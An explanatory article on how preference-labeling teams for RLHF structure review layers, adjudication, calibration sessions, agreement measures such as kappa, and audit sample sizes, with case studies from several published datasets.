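# Review layers, adjudication and calibration meetings in teams that label human preferences

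## What is a preference label, and why does it need a second look?

A preference label records one person's judgment that one of two responses from a language model is better than the other. AI companies and academic groups collect thousands of these labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model towards the kind of response people choose. They rely on people's choices because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

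The person who makes the judgment is the rater. Raters make mistakes and read the same instructions differently, so teams also pay reviewers to check the labels. Reviewers may be senior raters, contractors or the team's own researchers. Each stage at which people with more authority check the work is a review layer. Few people have measured how much this checking helps. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) found only a few works that had thoroughly investigated how a given checking method affects quality. They also examined publications that introduced text datasets and judged the quality management subpar in 30% of them. Even less is known about preference data. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers released all their human preference data together with their collection methods.

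### One comparison, from rater to reward model

Suppose a tenant types, "Write an email asking my landlord to fix the heating. It has been off since Monday." The model produces two responses. Response A is four friendly sentences. Response B is 200 words long, cites the landlord's legal duty to repair, sets a deadline of seven days, and says the heating has been off since Sunday. In a task called a comparison, a rater reads the prompt and both responses side by side, then picks a point on a scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The rater likes the firm tone of Response B and marks "B slightly better".

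Scales differ between teams. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that allows no tie. He also notes that teams have often reduced the answer to a binary signal before training, which removes the "slightly" and leaves only "B over A". The label means only that the labeler preferred B to the one alternative on the screen, so both emails could be bad.

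The team then trains a reward model, which gives any response a single score and so predicts which of two responses people would prefer. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r_B − r_A), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores B at 1.2 and A at 0.7. The gap is 0.5, and the predicted probability that a person prefers B is 0.62. If the rater chooses B, the training loss is −ln 0.62, about 0.47, and training reduces it by widening the gap. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.38, about 0.97, and training reduces it by narrowing the gap. The strength of the push on the gap equals the probability the model assigned to the answer the rater did not choose, which is 0.38 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. So when a reward model already favors the better answer, a wrong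 label changes it more than a correct one does.

Finally, the team trains the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from the model it started from. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reward model can score any output based on comparatively little human feedback. Any oddities in those few labels can therefore affect many outputs, which is the basic reason for checking them.

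### Why a second rater might choose A

A second rater sees the same two emails and marks A. This can happen in three quite different ways, and the two labels in the data don't show which one occurred.

The first rater may have slipped by overlooking the wrong day in response B or clicking on the wrong side of the screen, in which case she would withdraw the label if someone asked her to look again. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measured this carefully in a related task. Four annotators decided, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. A month or more later, the same four people judged everyone's reasons, including their own, without names attached. They stood by 1,712 of their own 1,933 reasons, or about 89%. After the researchers dropped the rest,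 agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a coefficient where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but items still had an average of 1.5 different labels. The 11% is not a slip rate for preference labels, because the researchers had chosen sentences on which earlier annotators disagreed, and the annotators read each other's reasons before judging their own, so some may have changed their minds rather than caught a mistake. Still, the data clearly contained both slips and legitimate differences.

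Alternatively, both raters may have read carefully, but the guidelines do not settle the case. For example, one rule may ask for the most useful response while another tells raters to mark down legal claims they cannot verify, with no word on which comes first. Buyl and colleagues sort comparisons into three groups: consensus, where all the principles that bear on the pair favor the same response; conflict, where at least two favor opposite responses; and indifference, where no principle favors either. They took 21 principles from an earlier project, used the language model GPT-4o to apply each one separately to two safety datasets, and found conflict in 15–20% of pairs. That share depends heavily on the choice of principles and on GPT-4o's reading of them. Their observation about revising principles seems more likely to hold in other settings. Adding a principle covers some pairs that no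 rule touched before but probably creates new conflicts, while narrowing a principle removes conflicts but leaves more pairs uncovered, so lengthening the guidelines does not eventually make them complete. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) goes further and treats every preference decision as interpretation, since a rule such as "avoid harm" does not specify in advance how to weigh it against other rules.

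Raters can also interpret the same word differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of "helpful", which one rater understands as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as actionable. An apparent difference in preference is then a difference in how the raters understood the question.

Or the second rater simply likes short emails. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the sources of disagreement in two preference datasets, MultiPref, with four raters per comparison, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in the first and 24% in the second, even after the researchers set aside cases where everyone's preference was slight. In samples of those disagreements, the length of the responses played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, formatting in 20%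 and 32%, and aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%. Vague prompts accounted for another 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which one rater may miss or weigh lightly, figured in 14% and 24%. (One disagreement can have several sources, so the shares overlap.)

The researchers inferred the sources of disagreement from the texts without asking the raters. Anyone who sees a long response next to a short one can name length as a factor, whether or not it mattered to the rater. When three of the researchers independently classified the same examples, they agreed only moderately on the sources. The finding that most disagreement is not error would probably hold even if many examples were misclassified, but the exact shares might not.

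All of this assumes that each rater has a preference to report, which is not always so. Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. This is an extreme case, picked from 44 in which the scores had shifted by at least 15 points. They also grant that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task than answering a question about abstract preferences. But raters are inconsistent in comparisons too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and chose the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for the 46 comparisons where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% for the 29 where they had said "slightly better", but with so few comparisons the difference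 could easily be chance. If raters often disagree with themselves after three days, a reviewer's disagreement with a rater is weak evidence that the rater made a mistake.

More review mostly removes slips, provided the reviewer looks more carefully than the rater did. It also reveals gaps in the guidelines but does not fill them. If reviewers keep changing labels on emails with legal claims and nobody writes down a rule, the next hundred raters will split in the same way. Review cannot resolve differences in taste. A reviewer who changes "B" to "A" because she prefers short emails has replaced the rater's taste with her own.

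A team may want to overwrite disagreement between its annotators. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) describes a prescriptive approach, in which the guidelines set out one belief and every annotator applies it. Disagreement then means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, and the team needs to act in either case. This suits a company that wants its model to write in a single house style. If a team wants to learn what different people like, overwriting their disagreement destroys information, and the team may do better to keep the split in the label.

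### Audit, adjudication and calibration session

Teams use the word "review" for activities that answer different questions.

In an audit, a reviewer checks a sample, say 50 labels out of 1,000, to judge whether the batch is good enough, and the team accepts it or sends it back. The tenant's email matters here only as one of the 50. In adjudication, someone decides what label a particular comparison should carry, such as the email after two raters have disagreed on it. A calibration session tests whether the raters share a standard. Ten of them label the email separately, compare answers and argue about legal claims until they agree how the guidelines apply. The main purpose is to settle how they will treat similar emails, and the label for this one is almost a by-product.

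Klie and colleagues recommend a cycle that keeps these steps separate. The team labels a batch, evaluates it and, if the quality is good enough, adjudicates. Otherwise, it retrains the annotators, clarifies the guidelines or returns the batch for correction. A team that confuses the steps can leave problems unsolved, because auditing 50 labels in a batch of 1,000 does not correct any errors in the other 950, and adjudicating every dispute in one batch does not prevent the same disputes in the next.

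### Agreement rate and kappa

The commonest summary of how raters compare is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same label. Suppose two raters each label the same 100 comparisons, with no ties:

| | Rater 2 chose A | Rater 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater 1 chose B | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 35 = 75 comparisons, so the agreement rate is 0.75. Some of that would happen even if neither had read a word. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, set out the standard correction, Cohen's kappa. It takes the agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved and divides it by the agreement beyond chance that was possible:

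kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement comes from each rater's totals. Rater 1 chose A half the time and rater 2 chose A 55% of the time, so by chance both would choose A in 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275 of cases and both would choose B in 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225. Expected agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50.

When annotators compare two options shown in shuffled order, the agreement expected by chance is nearly always close to one half, so kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labeled each of 5,651 comparisons between research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, which gives an estimated kappa of 0.43, close to the actual average of 0.412. The same judgments therefore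 look less impressive when reported as a kappa than as a percentage.

Percent agreement and kappa can differ sharply when one category dominates. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations met a condition. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was exactly zero because that much agreement is expected by chance when nearly everything falls into one category. With almost no exceptions among the pairs, the annotators had little opportunity to show that they could recognize one, so the zero is not evidence of bad work.

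Even the choice of category names can change kappa. Suppose two raters each make the same 100 comparisons between a new model and an old one. Both choose the new model 85 times, both choose the old one 5 times, and they split on the other 10, five each way. If the categories are "new" and "old", expected agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.44. If the same judgments are recorded as "left" and "right", with the order of the responses shuffled, expected agreement is about 0.50 and kappa is about 0.80. A kappa reported without its categories and their totals is therefore hard to compare with any other.

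### Why agreement is not correctness

Agreement measures reliability, which is whether different people, or the same person later, give the same label. Reliable labels can still be incorrect. Artstein and Poesio warn that good agreement "cannot ensure validity", since two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. If both raters of the tenant's emails miss the wrong day, they agree on a label that each would withdraw on noticing the mistake. Shared leanings have the same effect across many labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists, among common sources of error in preference data, that longer answers look more helpful and that people choose fluent answers that are wrong. Two raters who both favour longer answers will agree more often because of it. Repeating the items would not reveal this shared leaning, or a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative".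 Ghafouri and colleagues note that such a rater can look highly consistent while answering a different question from the one the team meant.

Preference labels are also hard to check because whether one is correct depends on what the team wants it to record. A reviewer who knows the team's guidelines can at least sometimes tell that a label doesn't follow them, but only this tenant could say which email they would rather send.

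Low agreement is just as ambiguous. The experts who compared research reports reached agreement of 0.503 on questions of law and regulation but only 0.348 on the arts. It seems likelier that legal answers offer more to check than that the experts took less care over the arts. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise report that inconsistent ratings persist among people who pass attention checks. In their data on harmful prompts, the less consistent raters also gave systematically lower harm ratings, so removing them reduced noise but also reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether removing these raters would improve a reward model.

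## How have labeling teams arranged their layers of review?

Nobody can look up the right answer to a comparison, so a team has to decide whose judgment to check its raters against. Some teams use their own researchers, some use senior raters, and some pay more raters of the same rank. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats this as one of several open design decisions, along with how many people should judge each item and whether to preserve or average out their disagreement. It notes that current teams make these decisions in "strikingly different ways".

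### Researchers as the standard

In 2020 an OpenAI team trained models to summarize Reddit posts and described in some detail how it had collected human comparisons of the summaries. Its account covers the management of raters much more fully than several later ones do, though the models are long obsolete and the task was narrow (about two thirds of the posts were about relationships).

The researchers started by comparing many pairs of summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same, talked through the disagreements, and drafted instructions for a larger group. They recruited that group through the freelancing platform Upwork and the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge, and paid raters by the hour rather than by the comparison.

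New raters began with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who reached a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers.

In the main work, a rater first read the summaries without the original post and wrote down what she took them to mean. The team found that this exposed ambiguities she might have missed after reading the post. She then compared the summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident she was that one was better. Most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a pool shared with other raters. The team used agreement on these shared questions as a crude measure of quality and could show raters where they had disagreed with others.

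The researchers occasionally did some of the comparisons themselves to see how often each rater agreed with them. For each rater, they worked out a confidence level above which the rater's labels should match the researchers' 80% of the time on average, and used only labels above that level when choosing between reward models. They ran a chat room where raters could discuss difficult cases, held office hours, and occasionally went over disagreements with a rater on a video call. The team kept good raters throughout the project and fired the weakest. Most batches also included a standard type of comparison to guard against drift, a gradual change in the standard that raters apply.

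Nearly all of this effort focused on the raters. OpenAI did not describe any reviewers checking finished comparisons and changing the labels, and judging by its agreement figures, such a review might have achieved little.

| Who agreed with whom | On which comparisons | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with researchers | Two summaries from the same small model | 77% ± 2 |
| Researchers with each other | Two summaries from the same small model | 73% ± 4 |
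| Raters with researchers | All training data (estimate) | 73% ± 3 |
| Raters with each other | All training data | 72% |
| Researchers with each other | Hardest type | about 65% |
| Researchers with each other | Easiest type | about 80% |
| Researchers with each other | Cases they had discussed | about 95% |

For the agreement between raters and researchers, the team ignored how confident people were and left out comparisons where either person was indifferent.

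The contractors agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. If every disagreement with a researcher counted as a mistake, the contractors would have had an error rate of 23% and the researchers 27%, a difference within the margins of error. The team attributed much of the disagreement to difficult and subjective comparisons.

The 95% figure is harder to interpret because two people who have discussed a comparison no longer give independent answers. The discussion may have brought them to a shared standard, or one may have deferred to the other. OpenAI did not report how many comparisons the researchers discussed, or whether they agreed more often on new ones afterwards.

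The team also tried using its checks to filter the data, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that raters had marked as low confidence were less useful than the others but still worth including, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not help. Taking the majority of three labels increased agreement with the researchers, but the team usually preferred to have raters label new comparisons. This was one project with one kind of text, but it suggests that labels that fail a check may still be useful for training.

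### Screening before the work starts

For InstructGPT, a model trained to follow written instructions, OpenAI needed judgments on a much wider range of requests, some of them sensitive. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI. According to its appendix, the researchers screened candidates by asking them to flag sensitive content in examples the researchers had labeled, rank several outputs for the same prompt, and write responses to delicate prompts. Candidates also stated for which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels and a score of 6 on a scale of 1 to 7 for the written responses, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice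 subjectively.

A 75% agreement cutoff is stricter than it sounds. On the Reddit summaries, a typical OpenAI researcher agreed with a colleague slightly less often than that. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a cutoff close to the rate at which experts agree with each other probably selects in part for people who happen to share the researchers' taste.

The screening may not have made raters more consistent with each other. Ouyang and colleagues also hired an unscreened group from the same vendors, to see whether people who had produced no training data would like the model too. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (± 1.5) and the unscreened raters 77.3% (± 1.3). This does not show that screening backfired, because the two groups may have judged different material and the researchers designed the screening test mainly to find people who recognize harmful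 content. But it does make a high agreement rate poor evidence of careful selection.

Raters on the project ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, and the team trained on every pair within a ranking, which gives 6 pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine. A rater who accidentally puts the best of four outputs last gets three of the six pairs wrong. A reviewer who samples individual pairs could therefore find the same mistake several times and count it as several.

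The instructions also changed during the project. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose a rater following the earlier instructions compared the two emails to the landlord and chose response B as more useful, although it gave the wrong day. A reviewer following the later instructions might well overturn that label, even though the rater had done nothing wrong. The overturn rate, the share of checked labels that a reviewer changes or marks as wrong, is informative about raters only if the reviewer applies the instructions the raters had at the time.

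The appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* mentions that the researchers gave feedback as the work went on. It does not describe a review layer for finished rankings or report what share of labels was checked.

### Senior raters who check every batch

A consortium that built a family of Polish language models used more layers. *PLLuM* (2025) reports that the consortium collected about 57,000 preference pairs from raters, roughly 40% of whom were the project's own researchers and trained specialists and the rest outside contractors. All raters first judged 100 samples for which the project already had expert labels. They received individual reports on their errors and attended group debriefings on how to read the guidelines. Only those whose agreement with the experts reached the project's threshold went on to the actual labeling.

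A team of senior reviewers, called super-annotators, then spot-checked each batch. They looked for extreme or unexpected ratings, too many ties, signs of fatigue, and criteria that a rater had applied differently to similar examples. Particular findings led to particular responses:

- If ratings looked inconsistent or unjustified, the reviewer sent feedback or asked the rater to explain them.
- If labels on similar prompts conflicted, the reviewer looked for a misunderstanding and flagged any gap in the guidelines.
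- If a rater skipped unusually many tasks, the reviewer examined how difficult the samples were and how much work the rater had.
- If a case turned on bias, invented facts or current events, the reviewer passed it to an ethics lead or to language experts.

The last of these is an escalation, in which a reviewer passes an item to a higher layer because it meets a stated condition. The others are mostly ways to find out why a label looks odd before anyone changes it. This makes sense for preferences, where an unusual label isn't necessarily a mistake.

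The scheme depends on bad labels looking odd, so a rater who always favors the longer response would probably pass every spot check. The reviewers also had to see the ratings to notice odd ones, so this was not blind review, in which the reviewer judges an item without seeing the rater's label.

About 2,300 of the pairs escaped this kind of check for a different reason. They came from scores that raters gave to single responses, and the project apparently assigned the two responses in each pair to different raters. The response with the higher average score became the preferred one. If one rater was half a point stricter than the other, the preference may reflect that strictness rather than a difference between the responses. A reviewer who checked each score separately could find both reasonable and miss the problem.

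Raters also shaped the data before any reviewer saw it, because they could skip up to 40% of ranking tasks. They were supposed to skip only in exceptional cases, such as vague prompts, claims they could not verify, or topics beyond their expertise. *PLLuM* does not report what share of labels the super-annotators checked or how many they judged inadequate. Each ranking of four responses yielded about six training pairs, so checking even a small sample of rankings would have covered many more pairs.

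### More raters in place of a reviewer

At Nvidia, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five independent judgments on every comparison and used a formula to decide the result, so no one had the final say. They took this procedure from an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI managed the raters for general, scientific and coding tasks, and the company Translated managed those for languages other than English. Raters for specialist tasks needed a relevant degree, experience in software engineering or fluency in the language.

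Each rater chose a point on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two to justify the choice. If a rater declared both responses invalid, the team removed the comparison. Otherwise, the team kept the three judgments closest to each other and rounded their average to the nearest whole number, unless those three lay more than two points apart, in which case it dropped the comparison.

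Suppose five raters judge the emails to the landlord, with negative scores favoring A and positive scores favoring B, and give −2, −1, +1, +2 and +2. The three closest judgments are +1, +2 and +2. Their average is 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the final label is "B is better", and the two raters who preferred A have no effect on it. If there had been only three raters, and they had given −1, +1 and +1, the average would round to zero, which is a tie. The team kept ties in the published dataset but did not train its reward models on them.

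In a companion paper, *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the reason for dropping outliers. They inspected early feedback on single responses and concluded that outliers "tend to be mistaken", for example when one person finds a response slightly helpful and four find it perfectly helpful. That is plausible for a four-to-one split but much less convincing for a three-to-two split, as in the emails, since most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined did not involve errors.

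The filter also makes the reported agreement almost uninformative. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the final data, using a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Suppose five raters ignored the emails and each picked one of the six points at random. At least three would always favor the same response, because there are only two, and their ratings would lie within two points of each other, because each side of the scale has only three points. The rule against wide disagreement could therefore never remove a comparison with five valid judgments. Across all possible combinations, the three closest random judgments would still produce a weighted kappa between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on whether the step from −1 to +1 counts as one point or two.

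Agreement reported after this kind of filter mostly reflects the filter, although the real raters were surely not guessing, and many comparisons may have had only three judgments, which leaves no outlier to drop. The paper lists the filter among the reasons for its high agreement figure, alongside strict recruitment and the removal of weak raters. Agreement among all the original judgments, or the share of comparisons that the filter removed, would better show how well the raters worked.

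Other teams also discard samples they cannot agree on. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students supplied the preferences for a test set for reward models. The team removed 23% of the samples because the criteria for judging were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because it could not reach a consensus. The paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.701. If the team calculated it after the removals, it is inflated in the same way.

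Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large-scale project to curate preference data, could consult search engines and leading language models. They prioritized pairs where the preference seemed objective and uncontroversial, and the team discarded a pair if an annotator could not tell which response was better. Nvidia allowed its raters to search the internet but prohibited language models. Access to such tools probably helps raters catch factual errors, but two raters, or a rater and a reviewer, may agree because they consulted the same model.

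Discarding unsettled pairs takes little effort and avoids arguments about who is right. But it leaves fewer cases that people disagree on, so a reward model learns less about them, and a test set becomes easier than the work the model will later do.

### A blind second attempt

Scale AI describes a more elaborate process in an undated post about its data for training models on reasoning problems at the level of a PhD. It has four stages:

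1. An expert, called the attempter, solves the problem without seeing anyone else's solution.
2. A second expert, the reviewer, also solves it blind.
3. If the two have not reached the same answer, they discuss it until they reach a consensus.
4. Another round of human checking follows before the data goes to the customer.

At least three people therefore handle every item. The blind second attempt is the most valuable feature, because it prevents the reviewer from simply approving a plausible answer. Even so, the final human reviewers flagged 9% of items before the company improved the automated check that precedes their stage. The vendor reported this figure itself without giving the number of items, and some of the flags may have been mistaken. Still, it suggests that two experts who agree, or who have talked until they agree, can miss a noticeable number of problems.

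The process suits problems that have a correct answer. When the attempter and the reviewer differ on such a problem, at least one of them is wrong, and discussion has a good chance of revealing who, but when they differ on a preference, both may be right. Preference labeling would also require much more discussion. If two people agree on 73% of comparisons, as OpenAI's researchers did, about 270 of every 1,000 comparisons would go to discussion, and many of those discussions would end only because one person gave in. A team could keep the blind second judgment but record disagreements instead of requiring consensus.

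Scale AI also supplied raters for InstructGPT and HelpSteer3-Preference, but nothing in its description of the expert process suggests that those raters' comparisons went through the same four stages.

### What the vendor does out of sight

When a company buys labels, the vendor does much of the checking, and the buyer may know little about it. Wang and colleagues partly credit the quality of their data to removing underperforming annotators, but do not describe how the vendors identified them. Vendor practices may also have affected the judgments. Those from Scale AI's raters clustered around "better" on either side of the scale, while those from Translated's raters clustered around the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the multilingual prompts were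 easier and the responses to them more alike. It is impossible to tell the two explanations apart without knowing what the vendors told their raters.

For the companion dataset, *HelpSteer3*, one group wrote feedback on responses and a separate group edited the responses to follow it. Early on, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing, so the tasks went back for a second edit. The team then used 3,274 pairs of bad and good edits to train a model to tell them apart. The paper does not explain who found the bad edits or how many edits they had to read to find them.

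OpenAI has published less about its annotators since 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training data and values, found no further information about how the company hired, selected or prepared annotators for GPT-4 and later work. The survey therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI kept the shared pool, added layers of review or abandoned both.

### How common each practice is

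In the survey by Klie and colleagues, 41% of papers whose datasets involved human work reported a validation step, in which either experts or the annotators themselves checked the labels. The share with a true review layer must be lower, since people who recheck their own work have no more authority than before. Annotator training and qualification tests each appeared in 18% of papers, and feedback from experts or project managers appeared in 8%. The feedback figure rises to 22% when datasets annotated only by experts are excluded.

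For labeling tasks where several judgments had to be combined into one, 34% of papers reported a majority vote and 14% reported manual curation, in which a person decides the final label. In 8%, additional workers or experts broke ties after a vote. Another 46% did not report clearly, or at all, how they settled disagreements.

These figures include only the practices that papers reported. Klie and colleagues assume that many more teams gave training and feedback than mentioned it, especially teams that hired contractors. But they took their papers from leading conferences and call their statistics an "optimistic estimate" of practice in general. One author classified all the papers, although he went over them several times. The collection ends in November 2022, before the recent preference datasets described above, and covers published text datasets, so it offers no direct evidence about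 commercial teams that label preferences today. Those teams may check more because they have more money at stake, or less because no peer reviewer asks them about it.

Side by side, the documented arrangements for preference labels and expert problems look like this:

| Project | Who checks | Share checked | Blind? | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summarization team, 2020 | Other raters through a shared pool; researchers occasionally | 10–20% of each rater's questions in the pool; researchers' share not stated | Apparently, since both did the task themselves | It stays, and disagreements serve as feedback |
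| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | Researchers, when screening candidates | Not stated for finished labels | Not stated | Not stated |
| *PLLuM* | Senior raters | Part of every batch; share not stated | No | Reviewer asks for clarification, gives feedback, reassigns or escalates |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | Three to five raters of equal rank | All | Yes | The three closest judgments are averaged, or the comparison is dropped |
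| *Omni-Reward* | A small group of PhD students | Not stated | Not stated | Dropped if the group reaches no consensus |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Annotators with search engines and language models | Not stated | Not stated | Dropped if the annotator cannot decide |
| Expert reasoning problems, Scale AI | A second expert, then a final human check | All | Second attempt yes; final check not stated | Experts discuss differences until they agree |

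## How many labels must an audit check, and which ones?

Dataset builders who check a sample of finished labels usually pick a round number, such as 100 or 200, or a fixed share, such as 5%. Klie and colleagues surveyed text datasets and found 80 reported error rates, 64 of which came from checking only part of the data. The median sample was 200 items, and none of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size.

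Checking a fixed number of labels makes more sense than checking a fixed share, because the precision of an estimate depends mostly on how many labels the reviewer checks and very little on what share of the batch they make up. If 5% of labels are wrong, checking 5% of a batch of 1,000 means 50 checks and a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is too imprecise to act on. Checking 5% of a batch of 100,000 means 5,000 checks and a margin of about 0.6 points, which is more precise than most decisions require.

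The number of labels an audit must check varies greatly depending on whether the team wants to estimate the error rate, accept or reject a batch, or judge one rater. In the calculations below, an error is a label the reviewer would overturn. This assumes the reviewer is right, which is a large assumption for preferences.

### Estimating the error rate

Suppose a reviewer checks 60 labels from a large batch and finds nothing wrong. The best single guess is an error rate of zero, but a batch with some errors could easily produce the same result. If the true rate is ε, the chance of 60 correct labels in a row is (1 − ε)^60. That chance is still 5% when ε is 4.9%, so the team can rule out rates above roughly 5% and not much else. The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of checks. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the exact version:

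n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

Here δ is the risk of being wrong that the team will tolerate. If δ is 5%, ruling out an error rate above 5% takes 59 checks without an error, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299.

When the reviewer does find errors, the same reasoning gives a range for the true error rate. The lower end is the rate at which a sample would contain at least that many errors only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which a sample would contain that many or fewer only 2.5% of the time. This range is an exact 95% confidence interval, and intervals built this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of samples. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) recommend it over the simpler formula in many textbooks, which works badly when errors are rare. They also recommend allowing for the size of the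 batch, since nobody checks the same label twice and a sample of 200 already covers a fifth of a batch of 1,000.

For a batch of 1,000, they report these margins at 95% confidence:

| True error rate | 100 checks | 200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | ± 4 points | ± 2.75 points |
| 10% | ± 5.5 points | ± 3.75 points |

After 100 checks, a team with a true error rate of 5% often can't tell whether the rate is 2% or 8%. Doubling the number of checks narrows the margin of error, but doesn't halve it. In the survey, Klie and colleagues suggest checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. They calculate that 456 checks give a margin of about 2 percentage points when the true rate is 5%.

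Some recent projects do calculate their sample sizes. *IncompeBench* (2026), a test of music search, aimed for a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence and assumed the least favorable case, in which half the labels are wrong. This gave 385 checks. If the true error rate is near 5%, 385 checks give a margin of about 2 points, so the cautious assumption gave more precision than the researchers wanted. The calculation takes one line, and it at least shows readers what precision the researchers were aiming for.

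### Why a larger sample would not have saved TACRED

The survey cites TACRED as a warning about small samples. The dataset contains 106,264 sentences, each labeled with the relation between two things it mentions, such as a person and the city where they were born. Its creators checked 300 random sentences and judged 93.3% of the labels correct, an estimated error rate of about 6.7%. For *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) later had crowd workers relabel the whole dataset, and the new labels differed from the originals on 23.9% of sentences.

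Sampling error cannot explain this gap. Twenty errors in 300 checks give an interval of roughly 4% to 10% for the error rate. If the creators had judged sentences by the later standard and the true rate had been 23.9%, they would have expected about 72 errors.

A change of standard probably explains much of it. Stoica and colleagues revised several definitions because workers found them confusing. For one relation, the old rule required a company to have its headquarters in a city, while the new rule required only a branch or office there. "No relation" could therefore be the right label for a sentence about a branch office under the old rule and the wrong label under the new one. The team also merged relations that can rarely be told apart from a single sentence, and it dropped about 14,800 sentences, mostly because they were ambiguous. The new labels are also an imperfect standard, since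 the workers who made them agreed with each other 82.3% of the time.

*TACRED Revisited* (2020) reported a third, even higher figure for TACRED: over half of the labels it examined were wrong. However, it deliberately selected the 5,000 sentences that 49 existing models most often got wrong. This was a sensible way to find errors when a full check would have cost too much, but it makes the figure a poor estimate of the error rate of the whole dataset.

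If the original team had checked 3,000 sentences by its original standard, it would probably have found an error rate near 6.7% again, with a narrower interval around it. Preference teams face the same risk whenever they revise their guidelines. Auditors should report which version of the guidelines the reviewer applied, how the sample was drawn, and how many labels it contained.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

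Often the team only needs to know whether to use the batch or send it back, not the error rate. Acceptance sampling, which the US military first used to inspect equipment on delivery, is designed for this decision. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues believe they were the first to study it for data annotation.

The team first chooses an acceptable error rate, say 2%, at which it wants to accept the batch, and an unacceptable rate, say 5%, at which it wants to reject it. It then sets limits on two risks. In industry, the risk of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate is called the producer's risk, because the supplier bears it. The risk of accepting a batch at the unacceptable rate is the consumer's risk. One of the paper's two settings, called "relaxed", limits the producer's risk to 5% and the consumer's risk to 20%.

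For 1,000 comparisons, the smallest single plan that meets these targets is to check 175 labels at random and accept the batch if no more than 6 are wrong. The chance of acceptance then depends on the true error rate:

| True error rate in the batch | Chance that the team accepts it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 95% |
| 3% | 74% |
| 5% | 20% |

The plan gives no guarantee for batches with error rates between 2% and 5%, so a team that would be unhappy with a 3% error rate should choose different rates. The paper's "strict" setting uses an acceptable rate of 1%, an unacceptable rate of 3%, and risks of 1% and 10%. It requires 360 checks and allows 7 errors, so the team would check more than a third of the batch.

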